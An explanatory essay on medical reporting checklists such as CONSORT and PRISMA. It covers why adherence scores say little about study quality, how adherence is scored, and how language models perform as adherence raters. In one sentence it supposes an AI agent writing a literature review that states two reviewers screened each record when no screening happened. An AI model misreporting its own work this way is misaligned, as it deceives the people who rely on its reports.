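# Reporting checklists in science: what adherence shows about the quality of a study

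## What reporting guidelines ask for and what they are meant to do

A reporting guideline is a consensus list, usually a checklist, of the minimum information that a report of a given kind of study should contain. Medicine has hundreds of them. The best known is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), which covers randomised trials, in which chance decides which treatment each participant gets. PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses) covers systematic reviews, which use a stated method to gather and combine the existing studies on a question. Each entry in a checklist is called an item, and a report's adherence is the share of applicable items that a reader judges it to cover.

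When a report covers every item on a checklist, the reader can find a statement on each matter the list names. But how much can the reader learn from this about how well the researchers designed and ran the study and analysed the data? The answer may differ if the author is an AI agent, an AI system that carries out a task of many steps, such as a literature review. Whoever commissions such work can give the agent a list of required elements, as a journal gives one to an author. Most of the evidence on what such lists achieve comes from human authors in medicine, so applying it to AI agents requires further argument.

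### Why the lists exist

The EQUATOR Network's *A history of the evolution of guidelines for reporting medical research* (2015) describes complaints about the methods of medical research as early as 1917, and about its reporting as early as 1934. Critics of the reporting complained that people who read a published trial often could not tell what the researchers had done. Organised work on the problem came much later.

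*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper to the current checklist, gives figures on what trial reports leave out. In older samples, 89% of reports of rheumatoid arthritis trials and 44% of trial reports in general medical journals omitted the mechanism for assigning treatments. In a representative sample of trials from 2000, only 21% of reports described an adequate way of producing a random order. *Guidance for Developers of Health Research Reporting Guidelines* (Moher, Schulz and colleagues, 2010) cites a check of how well treatments were described in 80 trials and reviews that a journal for practising physicians had picked out as worth summarising. In 41 of them the description was inadequate, so a physician who believed the result would have had trouble acting on it.

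In *Better reporting of randomised controlled trials*, a *BMJ* editorial on the first CONSORT checklist, the statistician Douglas Altman (1996) argued that authors must give readers enough information to know how the trial was performed. The 2025 edition of CONSORT opens with a line of his: "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done".

That first checklist grew out of two 1994 initiatives, SORT and Asilomar. The CONSORT group revised it in 2001, adding a paper that explains the reason for each item, and again in 2010, when the list had 25 items. The current edition, which Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) published in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, has 30 items, or 42 entries if sub-items count separately. It also has a flow diagram, in which authors show how many people enrolled, entered each group, dropped out and were included in the analysis. The additions include items on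 how the researchers looked for harms, how they dealt with missing data, and what treatment the participants actually received, rather than the treatment planned.

For the 2025 edition, the organisers searched the literature for criticisms of the old checklist and built a database of research on bias in trials. They then surveyed people about possible changes in three rounds. The first round had 317 participants, including 198 statisticians and other methodologists, 47 journal editors and 17 patient representatives. Thirty invited experts discussed the results for two days in March 2023, taking advisory polls where opinions differed and setting no formal threshold for agreement. An item is therefore something that informed people who have considered the evidence think a reader needs to know. That is a good reason to report it, but a weaker reason to think that a count of reported items measures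 anything about the trial.

PRISMA has a similar history and size. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) replaced a 2009 checklist with a new one of 27 items, which also comes to 42 entries when sub-items are counted. Review authors must now give the full search strategy for every database they used, whereas the old checklist required it for only one. They must also say how many people screened each record, whether those people worked independently, and what automation tools they used in the selection, with details. The last requirement already covers some of the work that people now give to AI agents.

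Other kinds of study have their own lists. STROBE (Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology) is for studies in which researchers observe people without assigning them a treatment, and ARRIVE (Animal Research: Reporting of In Vivo Experiments) is for experiments on animals. The EQUATOR Network, which grew out of CONSORT and similar groups, has mapped these efforts and promoted their use since 2006. It began with one year of funding from a British health service body and a first meeting in Oxford with 27 participants, according to its *History* page. By 2018 its library held more than 400 guidelines, finished or in development, according to Moher's *Reporting guidelines* (2018), and *Ten simple rules for good research practice* later gave the number as 468. Journals endorse a guideline by stating that they recommend or require it. Thousands of journals have endorsed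 the major ones, according to *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals*.

### What the items let a reader judge

A hypothetical trial shows what the checklist items are for. A clinic tests whether a new tablet prevents migraine by giving 100 patients the tablet and another 100 a placebo, which has no active ingredient. After twelve weeks, each patient reports whether their number of migraine days has halved. To make mistakes visible, suppose the tablet does nothing, and 40 of every 100 patients improve whichever treatment they take.

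To randomise its patients, the clinic first has a computer produce a random order of "tablet" and "placebo", and each new patient takes the next place in it. With enough patients, this tends to balance the two groups, including on traits nobody has thought to measure. A later difference between the groups comes from the tablet or from luck, and probability theory can be used to calculate how large a difference would be surprising from luck alone. The order has to be unpredictable, but some researchers have used the word "random" for schemes such as alternating patients or assigning them by date of birth. Item 17a of CONSORT 2025 therefore requires "Who generated the random allocation sequence and the method used". A reader can rule out alternation if the report names a computer program and a statistician in another building, but not if it has only "patients were randomised".

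Allocation concealment keeps the next assignment hidden from the people who enrol participants. Without it, a nurse with a copy of the list might see that the next place is a placebo, ask a patient who has had a dreadful year to come back on Thursday, and give the place to somebody with milder attacks. After a few months of this, the two groups would differ before anyone had taken a treatment, even though the computer's order was random. A central computer or telephone service can conceal the assignments, and so can numbered, opaque, sealed envelopes if people handle them honestly. One team, whose report Hopewell and colleagues reproduce as a model, lined its envelopes with foil to block strong light and filmed them so that a second researcher could check the seals. Under item 18, authors describe "any steps to conceal the sequence until interventions were assigned".

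The item matters because, in several studies that Hopewell and colleagues cite, trials with inadequate or unclear concealment gave larger estimates of treatment effects than trials in which concealment was reported as adequate. This comparison groups trials in which researchers concealed allocation inadequately with trials in which they didn't report clearly what they had done.

Blinding starts after a patient has been assigned to a treatment. It means not telling people which treatment the patient is getting if knowing might influence them. In this trial the result is the patient's own report, and a patient who knows that she has the real tablet may feel better for it or want to please the doctor. So the placebo has to look and taste like the tablet. Unlike allocation concealment, blinding isn't always possible. For example, a patient can tell whether a blood sample was taken from her ear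 or her thumb.

Item 20a requires authors to report "Who was blinded after assignment to interventions" because they had long written only "double blind". When researchers surveyed authors about 200 trials with that label, they found 18 different combinations of people who had been blinded. In about one trial in five, the blinding did not cover the participants, the care providers or the data collectors. A reader who took "double blind" to mean that patients and doctors did not know who was getting which treatment would often have been wrong, even when the authors were honest.

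Finally, the analysis can mislead. Suppose 25 people in the tablet group stop taking it because it makes them queasy and their migraines are no better. All 25 come from the 60 who did not improve. If the researchers count only those who kept taking the tablet, they find that 40 out of 75 improved, or 53%, against 40% on placebo, so a useless tablet looks promising. An intention-to-treat analysis counts everybody in the group to which they were randomly assigned, whether or not they kept taking the tablet, and gives 40% in both groups. Item 21b requires a definition of who is in each analysis and in which group. Item 22b requires, for each group, "losses and exclusions after randomisation, together with reasons". Together, these items let a reader check whether the 25 people were left out of the analysis and why.

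In real trials, some of the 25 will also stop answering the clinic's calls, and then nobody knows whether they improved. The researchers can leave them out or estimate their outcomes, and either choice can bias the result. Trials commonly lose more than 10% of outcomes this way. Item 21c requires researchers to report how "missing data were handled in the analysis". The researchers choose the method, and readers need to know enough statistics to judge whether they chose well.

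### A clear report of a bad trial

Researchers could run the migraine trial well or badly and, separately, describe it well or badly. *Cars, CONSORT 2010, and Clinical Practice* (Williams, 2010), published in the journal *Trials*, crosses these two questions in a two-by-two table. Here is the same table with the migraine trial in each cell.

| | Good study | Flawed study |
|---|---|---|
| Clear report | A central computer assigned the patients, and the report explains how. The result may help a doctor decide. | The nurse had the list in her desk, and the report admits it. A reader can discount the result. |
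| Poor report | A central computer assigned the patients. The report has only "patients were randomised". | The nurse had the list in her desk. The report has only "patients were randomised". |

Williams, a dermatologist who also reviews and designs trials, puts both cells in the bottom row in a "grey zone of uncertainty" because readers cannot tell the good trials there from the bad ones. Researchers who checked trial protocols, the plans written before a trial starts, found that some trials had concealed the allocation properly even though their reports never mentioned it. Low adherence is therefore weak evidence that a study was bad.

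Reports in both cells of the top row can adhere fully to the guideline. Unlike the reports in the bottom row, they let a reader tell the left column from the right. This is a large gain, but only for a reader who reads the sentence about the nurse's desk and recognizes that it describes a problem. Anyone who only checks that the report has a sentence on allocation will give the two trials the same mark.

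The table also depends on the assumption that a clear report is true. Williams comes close to this point when he compares trials to used cars. He won't go to see a car without a full service history, but he grants that the history may be a bad one and that the registration document may be fake. If the clinic with the list in the desk wrote that a central computer had assigned the patients, its report would look the same as the one in the top left cell, however carefully someone read it. To tell them apart, the reader would need something made independently of the report, such as the computer's log. Similarly, an AI agent writing a literature review can easily generate the sentence "Two reviewers screened each record independently" whether or not any screening took place.

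### What the developers intend

The people who write these lists mostly agree that adherence should not be used as a measure of study quality. Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues (2020) make this case in *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms*. They work at the UK centre of the EQUATOR Network, so they are not opponents of checklists. They argue that a checklist is guidance for writing, whereas a measuring instrument needs tests of whether it measures what it should and whether two people using it get the same answer. As far as they know, nobody has run such tests when developing a reporting checklist. Even scoring how complete a report is, a more modest aim, is hard. They cite STREGA, a guideline for studies that link genes to disease, whose developers explicitly warned editors not to use it to screen manuscripts for "the quality or validity of the study".

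CONSORT and PRISMA carry similar warnings. Hopewell and colleagues write in the CONSORT 2025 statement that it is "not meant to be used as a quality assessment instrument", and explain in the companion paper that this is because it does not lay down correct methods. Page and colleagues say that PRISMA 2020 should not be used to assess the conduct or methodological quality of a review, and refer readers to other tools for that. For trials, the usual tools assess risk of bias, a structured judgement of how likely a study's methods are to have distorted its result. That judgement is possible only with a complete report. The developers roughly intend researchers to use the checklist to report what they did, and assessors to use a separate tool to judge it.

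Authors can satisfy some checklist items by reporting that they did not use a safeguard. PRISMA item 24 covers registration and the review protocol, two of the main protections against reviewers changing their plans after seeing the results. Authors can satisfy it by stating that they did not register the review or prepare a protocol. They can likewise satisfy CONSORT item 20a, which covers blinding, by stating that nobody in the trial was blinded.

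Reporting is harder to separate from conduct than the warnings suggest, however. CONSORT item 2 requires a registration number, which an author can supply only if the trial was registered. Item 29 requires an interpretation "consistent with results", and checking that means judging the authors' reasoning. A checklist can also affect a study before anyone writes the report. Williams describes challenging colleagues about their concealment procedures at the design stage because of CONSORT, and a British funding board he sat on wanted a draft flow diagram with every application. *Guidelines for Reporting Medical Research*, a critical appraisal from the time of the 25-item version, goes further and treats keeping badly designed trials out of print as the main aim of CONSORT's structure. The developers, Hopewell and colleagues, say only that the items can help researchers by drawing attention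 to issues they ought to consider. If that is right, adherence might correlate with quality to some degree, at least among authors who read the checklist early, though only measurement can show whether it does.

Some researchers have used the checklist as a quality score anyway. *Systematic Review on Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Safety of Pitavastatin in Dyslipidemia*, a review of trials of a cholesterol drug, graded trial quality with CONSORT 2010. It gave each trial 1, 0.5 or 0 on each of 25 criteria for how fully its report presented the information. Under this scheme, a trial that fully described handling allocation at the nurse's desk could get the same point for concealment as one that described using a central computer.

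The developers have also questioned whether the lists meaningfully improve even the reporting. In the published statement, Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials, in which reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete on 25 of 27 items. They caution that this cannot prove cause and effect. In their manuscript of the same paper, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (*CONSORT 2025 Statement*, authors' manuscript) also wrote that it was not clear whether the improvement went beyond "just checking more items", with authors satisfying the requirement without making the information more faithful or informative. This second caution is missing from the *BMJ* version.

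## How adherence is scored, by people and by language models

Adherence is a fraction:

adherence = items adequately reported ÷ items applicable

Anyone who scores adherence has to decide what counts as one item, which items apply to the study, and how much detail is adequate. Reporting guidelines mostly leave these decisions to the scorer, because their developers wrote them for authors. Logullo and colleagues found that researchers who score adherence have no common method, and different methods can give the same report very different scores.

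### From an item to a percentage

Many checklist items are too broad to score with a yes or a no, so careful scorers split them first. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, tested whether a journal's request for a completed ARRIVE checklist improved reporting in 672 manuscripts about animal experiments. They divided the 20 ARRIVE items into 38 sub-items, then wrote 108 questions that a rater could answer from the manuscript. Two of the questions only sorted the manuscripts by type. The steering committee dropped six more because ARRIVE did not strictly require the information, which left 100 for scoring. The committee dropped them after the raters had finished but before anyone knew which authors had received the request, so it couldn't pick questions to suit a result.

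Splitting a compound item matters because a paper must meet every part to satisfy the whole. One ARRIVE sub-item covers both the random assignment of animals to groups and the blinded assessment of results. Among manuscripts whose authors had not received a checklist, 8% satisfied the whole sub-item. When Hair and colleagues scored the two parts separately, 29% of the same manuscripts reported whether assignment was random and 19% reported blinded assessment.

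CONSORT has many compound items too. In *SPIRIT-CONSORT-ELM*, Jiang, Ying and colleagues (2026) turned 83 items from CONSORT and SPIRIT, its sister guideline for trial protocols, into 119 questions. They argue that a scorer who accepts any text on an item's subject will mark the item complete even when key parts are missing.

Next, the scorer decides whether each question applies. A question about water quality for fish clearly doesn't apply to an experiment on rats, and Hair's raters left it out of both the top and the bottom of the fraction. Item 14b of CONSORT 2010, on why a trial ended or was stopped, is harder to judge. If a trial ran to its planned end and the report never mentions stopping, raters could defensibly call the item either inapplicable or missing, and the two choices give different scores.

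Researchers then rate each entry, some with yes or no, some with "partially reported" as a third option, and some on a five-point scale. To see how much these choices matter, suppose a rater applies the 37 entries of CONSORT 2010 to a report of the migraine trial. Five entries don't apply. Of the other 32, the report covers 24 fully and 4 partly, and omits 4.

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Adherence |
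|---|---|---|
| No credit for partial reporting; leave out inapplicable entries | 24 ÷ 32 | 75% |
| Half credit for partial reporting; leave out inapplicable entries | 26 ÷ 32 | 81% |
| Full credit for partial reporting; leave out inapplicable entries | 28 ÷ 32 | 88% |
| No credit for partial reporting; count inapplicable entries as failures | 24 ÷ 37 | 65% |
| Full credit for partial reporting; count inapplicable entries as satisfied | 33 ÷ 37 | 89% |

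The report is the same in every row, so anyone comparing adherence figures from two studies needs to know both sets of rules. Even with the same rules, researchers may disagree about what percentage makes a report good. Logullo and colleagues point out that one study may require 70% and another 80%, although a guideline is supposed to list the minimum, which would make anything below 100% a failure. Almost no published report meets that standard. In the ARRIVE trial, no manuscript satisfied all 38 sub-items, and the typical one satisfied fewer than 40% of those that applied.

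### How far human raters agree

Hair and colleagues recruited raters from across biomedical research and trained them on ten manuscripts with model answers. To qualify, a rater had to get at least 80% of the answers right on three practice manuscripts in a row, including every answer on randomisation, blinding, sample size and excluded animals. Of 360 people who registered, 47 qualified. Two raters then scored each manuscript without seeing each other's answers, and a third resolved any disagreements. For 72% of the manuscripts, the first two raters agreed on at least 80% of the questions.

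That sounds good, but raters who mostly give the same answer will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters judge whether each of 100 trial reports describes allocation concealment. Both pass 83 reports and both fail 3. Each rater also passes 7 that the other fails. They therefore agree on 86% of the reports. But each passes 90 reports, and two people who passed 90% at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. The low value makes sense if the aim is to find omissions, because at least one rater failed 17 of the reports and both failed only 3 of those.

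Kappa can fall sharply just because nearly every report passes, so some researchers prefer another statistic, Gwet's AC1. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For these 100 reports, the AC1 estimate of chance agreement is 18%, which makes AC1 about 0.83. By conventional labels, a kappa of 0.22 is "fair" and an AC1 of 0.83 is "almost perfect", even though both come from the same two raters and the same answers. Several of the studies of language models below use AC1 and others use kappa, so their numbers can't be compared directly.

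On the ARRIVE questions, kappa ranged from 0.90 to −0.03. Raters agreed most on whether the title named the species, which they could check by reading one line. They agreed slightly less often than chance would predict on whether the manuscript explicitly specified the unit of analysis for at least one statistical test. The unit of analysis is whatever the test counts as one observation, such as a mouse, a litter or a slice of tissue. A researcher who takes ten slices from each of three mice and treats them as thirty independent observations will be far too confident in the result. Authors seldom state the unit in a sentence of its own, and raters probably differed over how clear a hint had to be to count as explicit.

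Reviewers of trial reports also agree more on some items than on others. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston, 2026) cites a comparison in which two trained reviewers agreed completely on whether reports gave the inclusion criteria, but had a kappa of only 0.53 on allocation concealment. Jiang's two annotators agreed least, with an AC1 of 0.33, on whether the researchers had planned their adjusted analyses in advance. So some of the items that readers most need for judging bias are scored the least reliably.

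### A form made for scoring

TRIPOD (Transparent Reporting of a multivariable prediction model for Individual Prognosis Or Diagnosis) is a guideline for studies that build or test formulas for predicting a patient's illness or its outcome. Its developers made a separate form for scoring adherence.

Item 4a of TRIPOD shows how the scoring form differs from the checklist. In the checklist, authors must describe the study design or source of data, separately for the patients used to develop the formula and those used to test it, "if applicable". On the scoring form, a rater first picks the column for the type of study: one that develops a formula, one that tests an existing formula, one that measures what an extra predictor adds, or one that both develops and tests the same formula. The column determines which parts of the item apply, so a study that both develops and tests a formula gets the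 point only if its authors describe the design or data source for both steps. Under the scoring instructions, authors must state this information in the report itself, and a reference to another article isn't enough.

The *Example of prefilled TRIPOD adherence data extraction checklist* has similar rules for the title, which scores a point only if it identifies the type of study, the patients and the outcome to be predicted. Raters should score the title and abstract last, because they can't tell whether a summary is complete until they have read the paper. Heus, Damen and colleagues (2019), in *Uniformity in measuring adherence to reporting guidelines*, recommend the same approach for other guidelines, with items split into specific elements, worded unambiguously, and accompanied by rules set in advance for when they apply.

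The form makes an adherence figure easier to interpret, because another team can find out what each point was given for. Scoring still requires judgement, and the form's developers found items with phrases such as "if relevant" the hardest to score.

Scoring also gives an independent view of what authors have done. *Citation and adherence to TRIPOD guidelines by published radiological prognostic models* reports a median adherence of 57% across 140 studies, with a range from 30% to 87%. Only one of the 140 studies published a completed TRIPOD checklist, and that study's adherence was 52%. One study proves little about checklists in general, but it shows that readers shouldn't treat an attached checklist as an adherence score.

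### Two reports with 80%

Even if every rater agreed on every item, the total wouldn't show which items were missing. Suppose two clinics each run the migraine trial and a rater scores their reports on a ten-item list. The first clinic's report doesn't say who funded the trial, and its title doesn't identify the trial as randomised. The second clinic's report doesn't say how the allocation was concealed or who was blinded. Both reports cover eight of the ten items, so both have an adherence of 80%.

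A reader of the first report can fairly complain about the funding, since the tablet's maker may have paid for the trial. But unlike a reader of the second report, she can work out whether a nurse could have steered patients between the groups and whether patients knew what they were taking when they counted their migraines.

The obvious fix is to give important items more weight. If concealment and blinding count three times as much as the other items, the first report gets 12 points out of 14, or 86%, and the second gets 8, or 57%. That ordering looks better, but the choice of three rather than two or ten is arbitrary. The right weight also depends on the trial. Blinding matters a great deal when patients report their own migraines, and less when researchers count deaths.

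A score with no explicit weights still weights some items more than others, because an item divided into more sub-items counts for more. In the ARRIVE scoring, the title has one sub-item, random assignment and blinded assessment share one, and housing and husbandry has three. Counting sub-items therefore gives housing and husbandry three times the weight of randomisation and blinding together, a weighting that probably no one would choose deliberately.

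A sum also lets strengths make up for weaknesses, even when a weakness biases the result. Naming the funder doesn't make a comparison fair if the nurse sent the worst cases to the placebo group. *Kurate* (Vowels and Cummins, 2026) describes an automated system that grades published studies from A to F on eight aspects of design and reporting. It also has a set of "deal-breakers", such as compromised randomisation, that can rule a paper out as evidence whatever its grade. In a collection of 4,347 papers, the system gave 280 an A and then excluded 72 of those. Nobody has yet checked the grades or exclusions against human judgements, so we can't tell from these figures how many of the A papers were unsound, but they do illustrate how often a paper can score well on average and still fail a test for serious flaws.

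A journal can use summed scores to track roughly whether its reports are becoming more complete, provided it applies the same checklist and scoring rules every year. For a single study, knowing which items are missing is more informative than knowing how many. The usual risk-of-bias tools have assessors judge each source of bias separately for the same reason.

### Language models as raters

Trained people need a long time to apply dozens of questions to each paper, so researchers have tried using language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Laï-king and Paroubek tested models on abstracts alone in *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025), an English version of a 2024 article. Their best combination of model and instructions matched experts' answers 85% of the time.

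Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, gave GPT-4 full articles with one CONSORT item at a time, and required a reason followed by "met" or "not met". On 50 trials with existing expert labels, its accuracy was 84%. They then used GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model with an accuracy of 81%, to rate 21,041 trials published between 1966 and 2024, keeping only its high-confidence answers. Average adherence rose from 27% before 1990 to 57% after 2010. Only 16% of all the reports described how the researchers had implemented the allocation. Four people checked the model's answers on 70 of the articles and judged 81% correct, 10% partly correct and 8% wrong, though seeing the model's answers may have made them more lenient.

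He, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from a similar accuracy. They tested 16 models on 150 trials published between 2020 and 2025. Two methodologists had judged each report on 37 CONSORT entries, and a senior colleague settled disagreements. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the two best models overall, matched these judgements 80.6% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.28.

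Part of the gap between the two studies comes from what their experts labelled. In the 50-trial set, experts marked the sentences that related to each CONSORT item. Laï-king and Paroubek object that such labels don't show whether the report satisfied the item. The experts in He's study judged whether the information was adequate, which is a harder question.

The two teams also disagreed about how to score a CONSORT item when the report doesn't mention the event it covers, such as a change to the trial's methods. The experts in He's study considered this a reporting failure and marked models wrong for answering "not applicable", which they often did. In Srinivasan's study, GPT-4o-mini often answered "not met", but the reviewers marked this wrong because they considered the item inapplicable. Srinivasan and colleagues dropped four such items from their analysis, three of which were among He's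 examples of typical errors. The same answer could therefore be right in one study and wrong in the other. Better models won't fix this, because the people setting the test have to decide how to score such items.

Other errors were clearly the models' own. Some models counted a description of how the researchers had produced the random order as proof that they had concealed it. In the migraine trial, such a model would score the order as concealed because a computer had printed the list, even though the nurse kept the list in her desk.

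### Why a high accuracy can hide missed omissions

In He's collection, the experts marked about 70% of the entries as adequately reported. A program that passed every entry would therefore be about 70% accurate, but would never find an omission. The best models were only about eleven percentage points more accurate than that.

He and colleagues also used the F1 score to measure the models' performance separately on adequately and inadequately reported entries. For omissions, F1 combines the share of real omissions that the model flags with the share of its flags that are correct, and it is high only if both are high. On adequately reported entries, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.887. On inadequately reported entries, the highest score was 0.385, from GPT-5 mini, and GPT-4o scored 0.166. If both shares were 0.385, the model would find about four in ten omissions, and about six in ten of its flags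 would be wrong.

The test's design may have contributed. He's team told the models to list only missing or inapplicable entries, and every other entry counted as a pass, including any the model had overlooked. The team also left out figures and tables, where trial reports often put some of the required information.

In *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking*, Kataoka, So and colleagues (2025) required models to give an answer for every checklist item, and the models still missed many omissions. Between September and November 2025, they tested ten models on ten systematic reviews and scored them against judgements that two human investigators had made independently and then reconciled. The models' average accuracy was about 79% when they received the text of the PRISMA checklist along with the review, and 45% when they had to rely on their general knowledge of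 PRISMA.

Accuracy ranged from 70.6% for GPT-4o to 82.8% for Grok-4-fast, but sensitivity and specificity are more useful for comparing the models. Sensitivity is the share of reported items correctly marked as reported, and specificity is the share of missing items correctly marked as missing. GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 97.3% and a specificity of 33.9%, so it marked about two-thirds of the missing items as reported. GPT-5 had a sensitivity of 77.2% and a specificity of 85.7%, so it wrongly flagged more reported items as missing but caught most of the omissions. Kataoka and colleagues suggest that highly sensitive models may suit initial screening. This seems wrong for an editor looking for omissions, who needs high specificity and can dismiss a false alarm by finding the relevant sentence in the paper.

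The team then ran Qwen3-Max on 120 reviews. Its accuracy was 78.2%, with a sensitivity of 95.1% and a specificity of 49.3%. If these two rates stayed the same elsewhere, a review that reported half the items would score about 73%, because the model would pass nearly all the reported items and about half of the missing ones. In a journal whose reviews reported 90% of the items, the model's accuracy would rise above 90%, even though it would be no better at finding omissions.

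The errors were also concentrated in certain items. On 14 items, Qwen3-Max passed every review in which the item was missing. Some of these items were missing from only a handful of reviews, but 92 of the 120 reviews failed to describe how the authors had prepared their tables and figures of results, and the model passed all 92. Reviews usually contain tables, so perhaps the model counted the tables themselves as a description of how they were prepared. It also passed 27 of the 28 reviews that did not adequately report how the authors had assessed the risk of bias in the included studies.

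### Results from 2026

Companies have since released stronger models than those these studies name, so the error rates may not hold for current models. The tests from 2026 show some improvement, but their methods differ too much to establish a trend.

In *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors*, Bilgin, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro apply the STROBE checklist to 17 observational studies of rheumatic disease. They compared the models' answers with those of five human reviewers and with the checklists completed by the studies' authors. Agreement across all raters was 85%, with an AC1 (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) of 0.826. These figures include agreement between humans, so they don't measure the models' accuracy. Both models agreed perfectly with the reviewers and authors on items such as whether a paper included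 its background and objectives. But the AC1 between Gemini 3 Pro and the most senior reviewer was below zero on the item about how researchers had dealt with patients who dropped out.

Bilgin and colleagues think the models relied on literal wording, while an experienced reviewer could work out the answer from a table or flow chart. This may not be a fault in the models, because the team had told them not to infer missing details, and Altman's principle was that readers should not have to. A strict rater and a knowledgeable one can disagree about a report because the knowledgeable one fills in the gaps. The team did not analyse the individual disagreements, so it is unclear which ratings were right.

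In February 2026, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5 answer each question from sentences that a smaller model had picked out as relevant. On 20 trials, each with a protocol and a report of results, GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.822 and an AC1 of 0.796 against the expert answers. When experts picked the sentences instead, F1 rose to 0.893, so a good part of the error came from failing to find the right passage. When GPT-5 was given the full text, F1 fell to 0.476, though this test covered only ten questions and five trials.

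The AC1 of 0.796 is close to the 0.782 between Jiang's two human annotators, but the figures come from different sets of articles. A fairer comparison, though on only six documents, uses those that both annotators had scored. There, the annotators agreed with each other more closely (AC1 0.841) than the automated method matched their agreed answers (0.684).

In a paper from October 2026, Vowels and Cummins tested Kurate against the same expert answers. Its AC1 was 0.94 on 30 trial protocols and 0.81 on 30 reports of results. A single human annotator had an AC1 of 0.89 against the agreed answers. These figures don't show that Kurate reads protocols better than people do, because Kurate's cover only 9 of the 119 questions for protocols and 15 for results, whereas the human figure covers all of them, including the hardest. The annotators also had an advantage because they had helped to settle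 the agreed answers. Kurate did worst on reports of results where the information was brief or scattered. It correctly extracted the justification for the sample size in 26 of 30 protocols but only 17 of 30 reports.

In September 2026, Tsybulnik and colleagues published a comparison of three language models that included no human ratings. Each model received the same instructions and scored the same 20 trials on 37 CONSORT entries. Average adherence was 80.8% according to ChatGPT-4o, 64.4% according to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 54.7% according to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.31 to 0.49. Without human ratings, the comparison can't show which model was most accurate, but if a journal rejected papers that scored below some threshold, many of its decisions would depend on which model it used.

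Some of that gap may come from the scoring rule. The team gave inapplicable entries zero points and kept the denominator at 37, so a model that marked an entry inapplicable lowered the score as much as one that marked it missing. The models differed most on why the trial ended or was stopped, an entry that human scorers also disagree on. The team also counted how many trials reached 90%, which it treated as a sign of good reporting. Five trials did when ChatGPT-4o scored them, and none did with the other two models. But under this rule, a trial with four inapplicable entries can score at most 33 out of 37, or 89%. In He's collection, the experts found an average of between five and six inapplicable entries per trial, so a typical trial report there could have included everything that applied and still scored below 90%.

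## What authors do when a journal requires a checklist

Many journals ask authors to submit a completed checklist with the manuscript, usually giving the page on which each item appears. Authors who do this carefully will find gaps in the paper and can fill them before submitting it. Others may just write in the page numbers and leave the paper unchanged. The best evidence on which happens comes from the ARRIVE trial, in which only some authors reporting animal studies were asked for a checklist.

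### A randomised trial of the request

Between March and June 2015, Hair and colleagues randomly assigned 1,689 new manuscripts at PLOS ONE to either the journal's usual handling or a checklist request. The journal published about 5,000 papers a year on animal experiments at the time. Its usual practice was to encourage authors to follow ARRIVE without asking for a checklist. In the request group, an extra email told authors that their manuscript could not advance to review until they had completed an ARRIVE checklist, with a page number for each item. If no checklist came, the journal asked once more and then let the manuscript advance anyway. Nobody at the journal compared the returned checklists with the manuscripts.

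Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the trial. Staff planned to attribute any unusual handling to variation within the editorial team if an author asked about it, but none did. The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts, 340 from the usual-handling group and 332 from the checklist group. (The trial's abstract misstates the total as 762.) Staff removed the checklists and any mention of submitting one before the raters saw the accepted papers.

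No paper in either group achieved full adherence, the main outcome. The journal's editors had estimated beforehand that the rate was close to zero, so the median is more informative. The median paper satisfied 36.8% of the applicable sub-items under usual handling and 39.5% after the request, a gain of about one sub-item. Of the 332 authors emailed, 301 returned a checklist, and leaving out the other 31 made little difference, so non-response doesn't explain the small effect.

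| What the paper reported | Usual handling | Checklist requested |
|---|---|---|
| Husbandry, such as food, temperature and light cycle | 52.1% | 74.1% |
| Whether assignment to groups was random | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| Blinded assessment of results | 18.8% | 19.2% |
| Exclusions of animals | 12.6% | 14.5% |
| Sample size calculation | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Housing | 0.3% | 2.7% |

Testing 38 sub-items at the usual 5% threshold would produce about two "significant" differences by luck, so Hair and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, only the improvement in husbandry was significant. They had not planned to look at random assignment separately from blinding, and ran no significance test on it. A gap of 12 percentage points between groups of about 300 would be unlikely by luck if it were the only comparison, but it was one of many.

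The request probably had a little more effect than the one significant result suggests. In the full results, 29 of the 38 sub-items were at least slightly more common in the checklist group, and six were less common. These comparisons all use the same papers, so they aren't 38 separate pieces of evidence, but the pattern looks more like a small general improvement than like none. Hair and colleagues had decided in advance that only a much larger gain would justify the extra work for authors. The request also increased the median time a manuscript spent in the editorial office from six days to nine.

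### Why husbandry improved and blinding did not

Authors had already finished the experiment when they got the email. Every laboratory feeds its mice and keeps them on a lighting schedule, so any author can look up these details and add a sentence about them, and no reviewer will think less of the paper for it. But if the person measuring the results was not blinded, the author can only add an admission of that. If this is the explanation, the checklist mostly led authors to report information that was easy to find and harmless to disclose.

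This explanation fits the other rows of the table less well. Researchers know how they housed their animals as well as they know what they fed them, but hardly any paper in either group satisfied the housing sub-item. Reporting of random assignment seems to have risen, although it was also too late to change how the animals had been assigned. Some authors may have randomised their animals but not thought to mention it until they saw the checklist. Others may have added the word "randomly" to the description of a less strict method. The raters had only the papers, so they couldn't tell these cases apart.

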